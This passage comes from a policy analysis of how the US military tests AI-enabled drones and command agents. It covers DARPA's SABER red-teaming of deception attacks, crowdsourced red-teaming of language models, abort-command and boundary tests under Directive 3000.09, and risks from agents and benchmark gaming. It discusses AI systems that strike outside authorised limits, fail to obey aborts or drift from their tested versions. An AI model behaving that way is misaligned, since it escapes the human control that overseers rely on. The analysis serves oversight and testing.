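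In July the FCC went further, stating that testers do not break the federal ban on deliberate interference with authorised radio signals if they control both the jammer and the drone they are jamming. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has asked the FCC to reconsider, arguing that the decision conflicts with the agency's earlier interpretation. Even if the decision stands, it should help more with tests of command-link jamming than of GPS jamming, because a tester can control both ends of a command link, while a GPS jammer affects every receiver within range.

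In August the Army also opened test ranges at four sites in the United States and one abroad to firms, which can apply without a government contract (Military Times, *Army opens test ranges to private industry*, 2026). It scheduled a test event with Ukraine-style jamming at Camp Grayling, Michigan, for the week of 13 September (U.S. Army, *Army opens premier test ranges to private industry for rapid innovation*). The event is planned for every quarter, but the Army does not guarantee applicants a particular site or date (TechRadar, *The US Army is opening up its training centers for private firms*). With Gauntlet III due about six months after Gauntlet II, a firm would have one or two chances to practise between them. In October the Army added two sites in Indiana (Brest, *Army expands test ranges available for drone companies in Indiana*, 2026).

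Testers at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona can recreate exactly the same radio conditions after a firm has worked on its product, to check whether the repair worked. The U.S. Army says they still need FCC and FAA approval to resolve some frequency conflicts.

The restrictions are meant to protect civilians. *Director of GPS Innovation Alliance warns of risks to civilians* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a fatal aircraft crash near a military test range has raised concerns about the expansion of jamming and spoofing (sending false navigation signals). Organisers can avoid some of the danger by connecting a drone's electronics to simulated signals in a shielded room. They could screen every entry this way and save the outdoor range for finalists.

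### Cyberattack and the supply chain

The Pentagon has much more experience testing systems against cyberattacks than against attacks on AI, but the gates and scoring criteria for Phase II mention neither kind of test. Applicants had to supply a parts list, information about foreign ownership and a certificate on banned telecommunications equipment. These documents help officials find suspicious suppliers but do not show whether an outsider could hack into the drone.

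A federal security review, quoted by the FCC, warned that someone could disable foreign-made drones "at will via software updates". Buying from an American firm removes the risk that a hostile manufacturer sends such an update, but an intruder who breaks into the firm's update server could still send one.

The Blue UAS list has a similar emphasis. Its cybersecurity checks may include attempts to break in, but the programme's public descriptions mostly cover inspections of parts and ownership. A buyer should ask the assessor whether anyone tried to take control of a working drone, which version they attacked and what they achieved. A specific finding, such as that an intruder could watch the video but not steer, is much more useful than a pass mark.

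Chris Bonzagni, who helped set up Blue UAS, told Defense News that requiring firms to prove compliance after every hardware or software upgrade hampered innovation. A cyber team could reduce this burden by concentrating on the parts an attacker would need to reach, such as the radio, update system and arming commands.

### DARPA's SABER programme

Jamming also gives firms a reason to rely more on AI, since a drone that can find its own target does not need a radio link for the final attack. The Phase II rules treat this ability as a possible advantage. A contest that tests jamming but not deception may therefore encourage firms to make their drones less vulnerable to jamming in ways that leave them more vulnerable to deception.

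The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds ambitious military research, is trying to develop realistic tests of this weakness, as described in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). Earlier researchers fooled AI models, but usually in controlled conditions and often with full access to the model. On a battlefield, an altered object has to fool the model from different angles and in changing light and weather, and the attacker may know little about the system. DARPA therefore regards it as an open question how well the laboratory attacks would work in practice.

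SABER's red team can use physical objects, cyber tools or electronic signals, as long as the attack affects the AI. Breaking in to steal a model and use it to design a better deception counts, but taking over a vehicle's steering directly does not. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, argues that testers have concentrated too much on the model. An attacker could also target the surroundings, sensors, data or communications, he told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*.

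The programme has two exercises, each with four week-long experiments over nine months. In one exercise the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the other it tries to stop drones from completing missions such as reconnaissance and strikes. The first experiment in each exercise uses existing tools and provides a baseline for the rest. DARPA then scores the red team with this formula:

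ARTE = 1 / (*aP* + *bT* + *cC*)

*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that DARPA sets. A higher score means a more effective red team. DARPA wants the score to rise 40% above the baseline by the ninth month.

Suppose the three weights are each one third. An attack that halves a drone's success rate, with time and cost both at 0.7, scores about 1.6. If the team reduces time and cost to 0.4, the score rises to 2.3, although the drone performs no worse than before. Counting time and cost makes sense for developing practical attacks, since an enemy also cares about them. A buyer deciding whether a drone is good enough should look at *P* separately.

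DARPA appears to have published no SABER results by early December 2026. Proposals were due in May 2025 and the work takes 24 months, so the programme could not have finished by then. Some findings may never become public. Participants in the exercises need a security clearance, and researchers need DARPA's approval before publishing, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025).

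The vehicles and drones that SABER tests come from existing DARPA and other government research projects, not from challenge-based procurement. The red team will share its findings with the systems' developers, but making the systems more robust is outside the programme's scope. Buyers who use challenges could still benefit from SABER's tools. DOT&E is a partner, and its manual already requires attempts to deceive AI models in live-fire testing. However, DARPA quotes Bastian as saying that no well-developed capability exists to assess deployed systems for these weaknesses, so DOT&E does not yet have a mature method for meeting this requirement.

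Contest organisers could also follow SABER in varying how much attackers know, from full access to the model to almost none. They could begin with computer tests in which attackers have full access, since these are cheap and give attackers their best chance. They would then take only the most worrying attacks to the range, to see whether they still work at a distance and in poor light.

### Crowdsourced red-teaming

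The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has tried a different method, in which many ordinary users look for faults. Its pilot with the non-profit Humane Intelligence tested three language models on two medical tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice. More than 200 participants, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, used fictional patients and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025).

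The volunteers found plenty to investigate, but the number of findings is not an error rate. Officials did not disclose how serious the findings were, how many were duplicates or how many conversations produced them. They also concealed the models' names to prevent bias, so an outside buyer cannot tell which model did worst. The office planned to turn the findings into datasets for testing future suppliers, and to write a playbook for other parts of the Pentagon.

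The pilot did not test challenge entries either, but its method would suit some of them. For example, a hundred officers could spend a day giving the software in DIU's Orchestrator challenge ambiguous, contradictory or mistaken orders for a fleet of simulated vehicles. The method would be much less useful for testing a drone's target recognition, because ordinary users cannot easily change what the drone's camera sees.

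### Why firms keep quiet about weaknesses

Suppose a firm in fifth place in the long-range contest discovers that certain markings make its drone lock on to the wrong vehicle. Its order is worth $18 million before munitions. If telling officials creates a 10% chance of losing that place, the firm would lose $1.8 million on average by reporting the flaw. It would lose nothing by staying silent, as long as no scenario includes such markings.

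The public leaderboard adds to the pressure, because investors and foreign customers can see a firm's rank but not whether it lost a place by reporting a fault that its rivals had missed or hidden. The rules also allow officials to share with other agencies and their contractors any details needed for testing. Officials must protect proprietary information, but firms may still be cautious about what they write in their applications.

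Organisers can have a similar problem, because an office that has to sell its own project has little reason to look for faults. DIU had been unable to find an armed service to take over Artemis and hoped that good results in Alaska would persuade one. It does deserve credit for letting reporters watch the crashes.

Firms need a way to report weaknesses privately without losing points. Full public disclosure would be a bad remedy, because an enemy could use the details. The Phase II rules already contain a small example of reporting without penalty. Winners must suggest spare parts based on their drones' "known failure modes", and by then an honest answer cannot lower their rank.

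### Comparing the remedies

The easiest remedy is to extend the hidden scenarios that the organisers already use. They could add altered vehicles or false signals without telling firms which to expect, which would give every firm a reason to look for its own weaknesses. But soldiers can include only the attacks they think of, and the firms will know about those by the next round.

Organisers could also pay bounties to firms that find faults in rivals' entries. Competitors understand the technology and would search hard. However, they would need access to each other's products, which could expose trade secrets, and a firm would probably stay silent about a fault that its own drone shared. Independent researchers would be a better choice, especially for flight software or radios that several designs use.

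A government red team could examine the winners more thoroughly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes red-teaming military AI before deployment and setting standard safety thresholds for purchases. Gauntlet II had ten winning places, so one team spending a week on each winner would need ten weeks. Ten drones of each design would cost about $400,000 in total at the contest's prices, not counting staff and test ranges. That is under 0.2% of what the Pentagon planned to spend on the 60,000 drones.

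If the red team worked before the Pentagon placed its orders, officials could still drop a winner, but deliveries would start ten weeks later unless several teams worked at once. The Pentagon could instead order immediately and refuse to accept any drones until the team had finished. The first half of each Phase II order was due two and a half months after the order date, so the team would have just enough time. Firms could correct most software faults in that period, but a bad radio or camera might already be in thousands of drones.

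Paying for fixes would make firms more willing to cooperate, but it could also reward careless work or tempt a firm to hide a known fault until the money was available. The Pentagon should pay only after testers have confirmed the repair, and only for faults that the firm could not reasonably have found earlier.

The most useful approach would combine hidden scenarios during the contest, red-team testing of the winners, and a promise not to deduct points for any weakness that a firm reports and fixes before a deadline. The fifth-placed firm could then admit its problem with the markings and keep its order, if testers confirmed the fix before troops received the drones.

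## Testing autonomous behaviour and human control

A drone that can find its own target may keep attacking when an enemy jams its radio link, but its operator can no longer correct it. Testers therefore need to know whether the drone attacks the targets its operator intended, and how long the operator can still stop it. The main US rules on this are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09.

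### Definitions in Directive 3000.09

The directive classifies weapons by what the operator decides, so a sophisticated missile can count as less autonomous than a crude drone. It has three categories:

- *Semi-autonomous.* The weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still find candidates, rank them and steer the final dive.
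- *Autonomous.* Once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- *Operator-supervised autonomous.* The weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but an operator can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

A "specific target group" has to be a particular set of objects, such as one formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general, so an operator who tells a drone to attack any T-72 it finds has not selected a target in the directive's sense.

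Weapons in every category must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the directive does not require manual control, although many people think it means a human must approve each strike. A commander can exercise judgement by assessing an area and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates by itself. Testers should therefore also check whether the commander could have predicted what the weapon would do after launch.

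The directive does not cover unarmed drones or munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones. A fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact is probably exempt, but it would come under the directive if its maker added a target lock.

### The testing it demands

These testing duties apply on every acquisition pathway, whether or not DOT&E oversees the weapon, so even a small contest purchase must meet them. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who takes countermeasures, look for unexpected behaviour, and confirm that engineers can reprogram the AI quickly. After the initial operational test, they must check that later changes have not damaged critical safety features.

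The directive's most useful requirement for a drone tester is that a weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further input from the operator.

The directive sets no pass marks or minimum number of trials. It makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so a contest organiser should ask that office whether any apply.

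It also resolves part of the uncertainty that the general testing instruction leaves about prototypes. Its definition of fielding includes putting a prototype into operational use but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Soldiers can therefore fly an autonomous drone in a Gauntlet without approval to field it, but their commanders need that approval before taking the same drone on operations.

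### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that somebody will monitor the weapon in service.

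Four kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles by attacking materiel, such as incoming missiles, when there is little time to react;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles by attacking materiel;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jammers.

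Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. The directive also calls for officials to record why a weapon is exempt, so a reviewer should ask for that record.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the directive's section on testing. The Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The public may still not learn of a waiver. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that officials would not discuss which weapons had gone through the review.

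The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and to review it every year. No new version appears to have become public by early December. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), an article of 23 September, still linked to the 2023 text. Anyone relying on the directive should check for a newer version and record which one they used.

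Congress may also write stricter terms into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would make the review process a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Under the bill, autonomous weapons would need a way for operators to intervene or end an attack, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. Contest organisers could ask for those records now. Without them, testers who see a drone hit the wrong truck may be unable to tell whether the operator or the software chose it.

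### Applying the directive to two drones

Suppose two firms enter drones in a contest. The first drone's operator selects a truck on the screen, and the drone follows it and dives even if the link fails. The second drone's operator draws a box on a map and chooses "military trucks". The drone then searches the box and strikes what it finds, with or without a link.

| | Lock-on drone | Search drone |
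|---|---|---|
| What the operator selects | One truck | An area, a time limit and a type of vehicle |
| Category | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous |
| Senior review | No | Yes |
| Main danger | The lock jumps to another object | The software mistakes a civilian or friendly truck for an enemy one |
| What it should do in doubt | Break off when it loses the truck | Attack nothing, and stop when it reaches a limit |

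Early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing their communications link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous, can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

The exemptions for supervised weapons do not apply to the search drone, because they cover only defensive uses and nobody can supervise a drone whose link is cut.

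The boundary between the two is less clear for groups of targets. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Testers could stage this by scattering the target vehicles and adding others of the same model. The organiser would need to decide beforehand which attacks count as errors. The safest rule is that a drone must break off its attack once it loses track of the vehicles the operator chose.

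A single product can also contain both modes. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly carry out a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to strike. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how officials intend a weapon to function, so they could treat a drone as semi-autonomous even if its software still contains a search mode. Testers should switch off the search mode, cut the link and confirm that the drone does not start looking for targets.

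Under Drone Dominance's Phase II rules, drones could earn credit for continuing after losing their link, a description that could fit either of these products. An organiser should classify each entry when the firm applies, because a search drone could otherwise win a large order that officials have no permission to field. The directive's working group can advise on request whether a weapon needs senior review.

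The first of the two reviews also fits contests poorly. Outside major programmes, formal development begins after a preliminary design review, and a commercial firm may have passed that point before its first contact with the Pentagon. The review before fielding may then be the only one, and it would come when refusal is most expensive.

Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence firms, whom the firms could consult voluntarily during development. They argue that testing a new AI model can take longer than building the next version, so a review that starts at the end of development is always out of date. The advice could help a small firm that doesn't realise its new software feature has turned a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. As with iDEX's facilitation teams, someone other than the advisers should judge the product.

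### Wrong and missed identifications

Target-recognition software can miss a real target or mistake something else for one. Engineers can usually trade one kind of error for the other by changing how confident the software must be before it reports a target, so a test that counts only one kind is easy to pass. The directive accepts this trade-off, noting that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

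Testers should report both errors separately for each condition. Suppose a drone's software finds 172 of 200 enemy trucks, or 86%. It might have found 152 of 160 in clear weather (95%) but only 20 of 40 in snow (50%). A commander planning a winter operation needs the figure for snow.

The share of wrong targets also depends on the mix of objects on the range. Suppose the software identifies 90% of enemy trucks correctly and mistakes 2% of civilian trucks for enemy ones. On a range with 50 of each, it would flag on average 45 enemy trucks and one civilian truck, so about 2% of its chosen targets would be civilian. On a road with five enemy trucks and 95 civilian ones, the same software would flag on average 4.5 enemy trucks and 1.9 civilian ones, so about 30% of its chosen targets would be civilian.

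This matters most for the search drone, which chooses a target from everything it sees. For the lock-on drone, testers should count how often the lock jumps to another object, especially when a similar vehicle crosses in front of the target or smoke hides it for a few seconds.

### Behaviour outside the intended conditions

No test can cover every place a drone might go, so testers also need to know what it does outside the conditions it was designed for. They can test the directive's time and area limits by placing a target it would otherwise attack just outside the search area, or by letting the time limit expire as it approaches a truck, and recording whether it attacks.

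Testers should repeat the boundary test with satellite navigation jammed, because a drone's ability to stay inside a map boundary depends on how accurately it estimates its own position. If the estimate is wrong by 500 metres, the drone could attack a truck almost 500 metres outside the boundary while its software records a lawful strike inside it. Testers therefore need to track the drone independently.

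When a search drone with a working link meets an unfamiliar situation, it can request help from its operator. Once the link is cut, the directive allows it only to end the attack. A test report should show how often the drone does this in unfamiliar conditions, such as fog, a type of terrain missing from its training data or a dirty lens.

### Obedience to abort commands

An abort test should measure how late an operator can still stop an attack. Suppose a drone dives at 30 metres per second towards a truck. If the operator needs two seconds to notice a child beside the truck and press the abort button, and the drone needs another 1.5 seconds to receive the command and turn away, it will travel 105 metres in that time. If the drone is closer than that when the child appears, the operator cannot stop the attack in time. A commander who knows this distance can decide whether to use the drone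 near a school.

Testers should send the abort command at several distances, over both strong and weak links, without telling the firm in advance which flights will include it. They should also record what the drone does next, since a drone that turns away from one truck and locks on to another has not carried out the command properly.

Abort tests cost less than real strikes because the drone survives them. By the same calculation as for failed flights, 59 aborts without a failure support a claim that fewer than 5% fail in those conditions. One drone could make many of these attempts in a day, whereas 59 real strikes would destroy 59 drones.

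### Whether the operator has time to judge

An operator may have a working abort button and still be too busy to use it. Suppose each drone needs a decision every two minutes and the operator needs 20 seconds to study the picture. One drone takes up a sixth of the operator's time, and six take up all of it. Requests will start to overlap with far fewer drones than that. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 500 metres while its request waits 20 seconds, so the picture may be out of date when the operator sees it.

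Testers can measure operators' judgement directly by planting mistakes in the software's requests. They might include 20 requests out of 100 in which the software has marked a friendly vehicle as a target, and count how many of those 20 the operator rejects. If the same operators reject 19 when supervising one drone but only 12 when supervising four, the extra drones have weakened human control, even if every operator says the workload was comfortable.

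The directive requires reviewers to verify before fielding that the interface, training and tactics have been shown to let operators exercise appropriate judgement. Operators must also be able to understand the display, see the weapon's status, and switch its functions on and off. A tester can check their understanding by hiding the labels on a few functions and asking trained soldiers which actions the drone will take by itself.

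### What a contest score captures

The Drone Dominance judges scored speed, accuracy and operator workload. These scores capture only part of what a tester needs to know about autonomy.

| Measure | Covered by the three scores? | A cheap addition |
|---|---|---|
| Missed targets | Partly, because they lower accuracy | Results for each condition |
| Wrong targets | Only if judges include forbidden objects and count attacks on them | Civilian and friendly vehicles near the target |
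| Behaviour outside limits | No | A target just beyond the boundary |
| Abort commands | No | Surprise aborts in some flights |
| Time to judge | Partly, because workload shows strain | Planted mistakes |

A speed score can reward weaker control. An operator who spends eight seconds checking a target will finish behind one who approves it immediately, unless the check prevents an error that the judges count. Low workload is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the display is clear or that the operator has stopped checking the software's proposals.

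Organisers can remove the conflict by starting the clock only after the operator approves the target, or by cancelling the speed points for any flight that ends in a wrong attack. Alongside the workload score, they should also report how many planted mistakes operators caught.

### AI agents in command and control

Some of the newest military AI advises commanders rather than controlling weapons. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options. An agent is a program that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own tools and sources of information. In the announcement, the Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" during development and fielding, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*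 (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026).

Directive 3000.09 may not help enforce that promise, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Under the directive's 2023 text, officials could reasonably exclude an agent that only proposes options, although a tired commander who accepts every option gives it much the same influence as an agent that makes the decisions.

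Richard and colleagues ask how much confidence current testing methods can justify in such systems. They approach this through an assurance case, which consists of a claim about the system, evidence, and an argument linking the evidence to the claim. For example, the claim might be that an agent identifies the nearest available ambulance helicopter, and the evidence might be 500 correct answers in exercises. The case would also need an argument that those exercises resemble real operations closely enough for the results to apply there.

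The researchers reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. They conclude that the argument is usually the weak part of the case. A programme can complete every required test and still have little reason to expect the same behaviour in service. Three of the assumptions show why:

- *Testers can specify the inputs.* An agent chooses which sources to consult. If testers examine it with three databases and it later starts using a fourth that is a day out of date, their results do not cover its new advice.
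- *Behaviour is repeatable.* Each step of an agent's work becomes the input to the next, so small variations can grow. If each step is right 98% of the time and the agent never corrects itself, a 20-step task will go right only about 67% of the time.
- *Evidence stays current.* An agent with a memory changes as it works. The one that commanders use in week six may behave differently from the one that testers approved in week one, even though nobody has issued an update.

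Testing agents separately can also miss faults that appear only when they work together. For example, one agent might sensibly recommend moving an artillery battery while another assigns the same battery to fire from its present position.

Richard and colleagues replace the general claim that a system is safe or effective with ten narrower claims. They think evidence could support several kinds of narrow claim if the methods for testing them mature. One is that an agent works within a mission with defined tasks and conditions. Another is that its whole sequence of steps was correct, since an agent can reach a good answer through dangerous steps. Testers could also check rules that software enforces while the agent runs, such as a block on unapproved databases, and measure how much results vary when they repeat a scenario.

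A buyer could make these claims easier to support by erasing the agent's memory after each mission and fixing its list of tools. This would keep the agent closer to the one testers examined, but it would also make it less useful, since it could not learn from earlier operations or consult a new source in an emergency. Until the methods improve, these restrictions seem worthwhile for advice that could lead to a strike.

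The study is a document review supplemented by interviews, and its five command scenarios are illustrations, so it does not measure how often military agents fail. Because it excludes narrower AI, such as a drone's image classifier, its conclusions apply more to software like that in DIU's Orchestrator challenge than to a target lock.

The paper's largest gap is human supervision. The researchers say this is one of the assumptions that agents weaken, because an operator may not understand what a changing system is doing or have time to intervene. But they do not assess methods for testing supervision, which would require experiments with people and a stable system they could learn to trust. All ten of the researchers' claims could hold for Agent Network even if its commanders approved bad options without noticing.

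### MYSTIC DEPOT

DIU and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had already asked industry for tools that could help fill this gap. In their March 2026 call, MYSTIC DEPOT, they requested an "evaluation harness", common software for testing any supplier's AI and scoring the results. They also wanted benchmarks based on government work, and gave firms until 24 March to respond, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing*.

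The harness must work on unclassified, classified and isolated networks. It must also simulate poor connections, run automated attacks on the AI and evaluate new models as suppliers release them. Officials could then repeat a test whenever an agent's model changed, at far lower cost than another exercise with troops.

The most valuable requirement is a comparison of people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. Michael Peck, a Defense News correspondent, quotes the call's question of whether the teams "achieve better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". Suppose that, in the same 100 exercises, officers choose an acceptable plan in 70, the AI in 80, and officers assisted by the AI in 78. The AI's help has improved the officers' results, but they have rejected some of its good plans and may also have accepted most of its mistakes. Testers could measure both by recording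 the AI's proposal and the officer's decision in each exercise.

Suppliers could train their models on the harness's benchmarks, just as drone firms could train theirs on contest targets. The call specifies that the harness should resist such gaming and forbids any systematic advantage for particular suppliers. Officials should also bar the firm that builds the harness from entering its own AI models in competitions that use it, since the firm would know the questions in advance.

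The harness could test an agent's advice or a drone operator's decisions on simulated pictures, but a contest for armed drones would still need the flights to show whether a real drone turns away in time after an abort command.

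## Deciding to field, and retesting after updates

After a prototype succeeds, officials must decide whether to buy more of it and whether troops may use it in operations. In a fast scheme, officials can make both decisions with one order if the products go straight to units that may soon deploy.

### Who may order production

Under the U.S. Code, a competitively chosen firm that successfully completes its prototype can receive a production order without a new competition, even if the original call never mentioned production. If the order costs more than $100 million, a senior official, such as a service's acquisition executive or the director of DIU, must approve it. That official must state in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives, and notify Congress. The law does not require a test report, whatever the size of the order.

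Orders from a challenge can easily stay below that threshold. Neros won an order for 14,000 drones in the second Drone Dominance round, which would cost about $82 million at the contest's prices and with the minimum share of munitions.

In December 2025 Congress widened another procurement route, which covers commercial products. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) explains that the Pentagon can order production without competition if it awarded the first contract through a general call and a "peer review, technical review, or operational review". A panel that only reads proposals could apparently satisfy this condition. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) adds that firms can negotiate the government's data rights in these deals, so officials may have to bargain for the data that testers need to examine later updates.

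A military service's acquisition executive can also select some weapon prototypes for production without competition. The service secretary may then move up to $50 million to start production before full funding arrives, according to PolicyRisk.

### When a prototype order becomes fielding

The law on prototype agreements does not limit the number of prototypes. It defines follow-on production as work for "continued or expanded use", so Congress evidently expected some prototypes to be in use already.

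Suppose the Pentagon orders 1,000 drones as prototypes. Testers use 150, and a brigade stores the other 850 for training. Six months later the brigade deploys and takes the 850 drones with it. Nobody has formally decided to field them or checked whether the evidence from the 150 tested justifies using the rest in combat.

A manager can spot this early by comparing the number ordered with the number testers will use. If most of the order will go to operational units, the manager should require fielding evidence before delivery, whatever the contract calls the product. The directive on autonomous weapons already treats a prototype in operational use as fielded.

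### A checklist of evidence

Before troops take a new AI drone on operations, the manager should be able to produce the following evidence.

| Evidence | Does a contest result supply it? |
|---|---|
| Written finding that the prototype succeeded | Partly. The ranking supports it, but officials must still make the finding |
| Results with ordinary troops in realistic conditions | Yes, for the conditions flown |
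| Soldiers' views on ease of use | Yes |
| Proof that the firm can build the product in quantity | Mostly, through factory visits and test deliveries |
| A low enough upper bound on the failure rate | Rarely, because there are too few flights |
| Safety release for the drone with its warhead | No |
| Results for wrong targets, lost links and aborted attacks | Only if the scenarios include them |
| Red-team report on cyberattack and deception | No |
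| Record showing that the delivered version matches the tested one | No |
| Plan for retesting updates, reporting incidents and withdrawing the product | No |

A contest gives its strongest evidence on usability. Roughly 60 operators from the Army, Marine Corps and special forces flew drones in Gauntlet I, according to Autonomy Global, so the verdict did not depend on a few enthusiasts. The version record is probably the easiest missing item to supply, since the firm already needs to know which software it has installed on each drone.

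### Replicator's target and deliveries

The Pentagon's Replicator initiative shows how hard it is to move from prototypes to large numbers of working systems. Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced it in August 2023. It aimed to field thousands of relatively cheap uncrewed systems by August 2025, to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. Officials chose systems including the Switchblade 600 attack drone and Anduril's Altius-600 and Ghost-X drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). They also chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and control.

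By the deadline, troops had received hundreds of systems, though the exact number is classified. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts 'successful transition' for Replicator initiative* (2025) reports that T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase at DIU, said thousands more were on contract when he left that summer. He declared "mission accomplished", according to Maher (2025), in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*. But the goal was to field the systems, and a contract alone does not do that. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's more important achievement was to change how the Pentagon buys such technology.

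DefenseScoop reported that a DIU official called Replicator a "prototype effort" that the unit was handing over to the armed services. By then military users already had hundreds of the drones, so troops were equipped with products that the buyer still considered prototypes.

Some of the delay began with the choice of products. The Wall Street Journal found that some systems were "unfinished or existed only as a concept" when officials selected them, according to Responsible Statecraft. The Pentagon also struggled to find software that could command large numbers of different drones. GAO similarly reported in July 2026 that some programmes had entered a rapid pathway with immature technology, which then delayed delivery. A short trial before selection might have saved time.

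The Pentagon later moved the whole portfolio from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, it confirmed to The Washington Times (2025). Defense One's opinion article *The Pentagon’s $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare* (2026) describes Replicator as officially dissolved.

### Two accidents with uncrewed boats

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an uncrewed Navy boat out of a Californian harbour for a test when the uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. The Navy command responsible told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the engine (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). It halted the activity for a safety review and added new procedures.

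Katrina Manson gives a fuller account in her book *Project Maven*, extracted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026). An operator on the dock had accidentally switched off the lock that kept the boat out of autonomous mode. In that mode, L3Harris software was set to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object. That rule makes sense at sea, but it was impossible to follow on a tow rope, and the captain could not take control.

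Engineers then added a physical button to block accidental commands and made the boats display their mode prominently. These remedies are better than telling operators to be careful, because a single mistaken message can no longer start a boat. L3Harris replied that the operator was not its employee and that its software had a proven ability to control a mix of uncrewed craft.

In July, during another test off California, one uncrewed boat stalled and a second hit it at speed, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision, which involved boats from Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. A person with direct knowledge blamed both accidents on software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and the autonomy software added to them. Saronic, BlackSea and the Navy declined to comment on the accidents.

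DIU then paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, according to two of Reuters' sources. An L3Harris executive said the company stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product.

Tests are supposed to reveal faults, so the accidents alone do not show that the Navy should not have bought the boats. The Pentagon told Reuters that it tests drones through a "competitive and iterative approach". But the Navy had already committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. When production runs this far ahead of testing, engineers may have to make each fix on boats that have already left the factory.

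Manson writes that Replicator's managers were still not comfortable putting live ammunition on an uncrewed vessel. Their restraint was sensible, because missing a delivery target was much better than arming boats they did not trust.

### Anduril's failed trials and its reply

Anduril, a defence start-up whose drones were among those chosen for Replicator, also had several failures. In May 2025, more than a dozen uncrewed boats running its Lattice software stopped during a Navy exercise, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Personnel spent the night towing them to shore. In a follow-up report, four sailors warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software was corrected, according to a Wall Street Journal account quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said it had handled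 the exercise safely.

That November, two Altius drones crashed during Air Force tests, one after falling 8,000 feet, according to Reuters' *US defense firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. In January, a Ghost drone had spun out of control and crashed near soldiers during an Army exercise in Germany.

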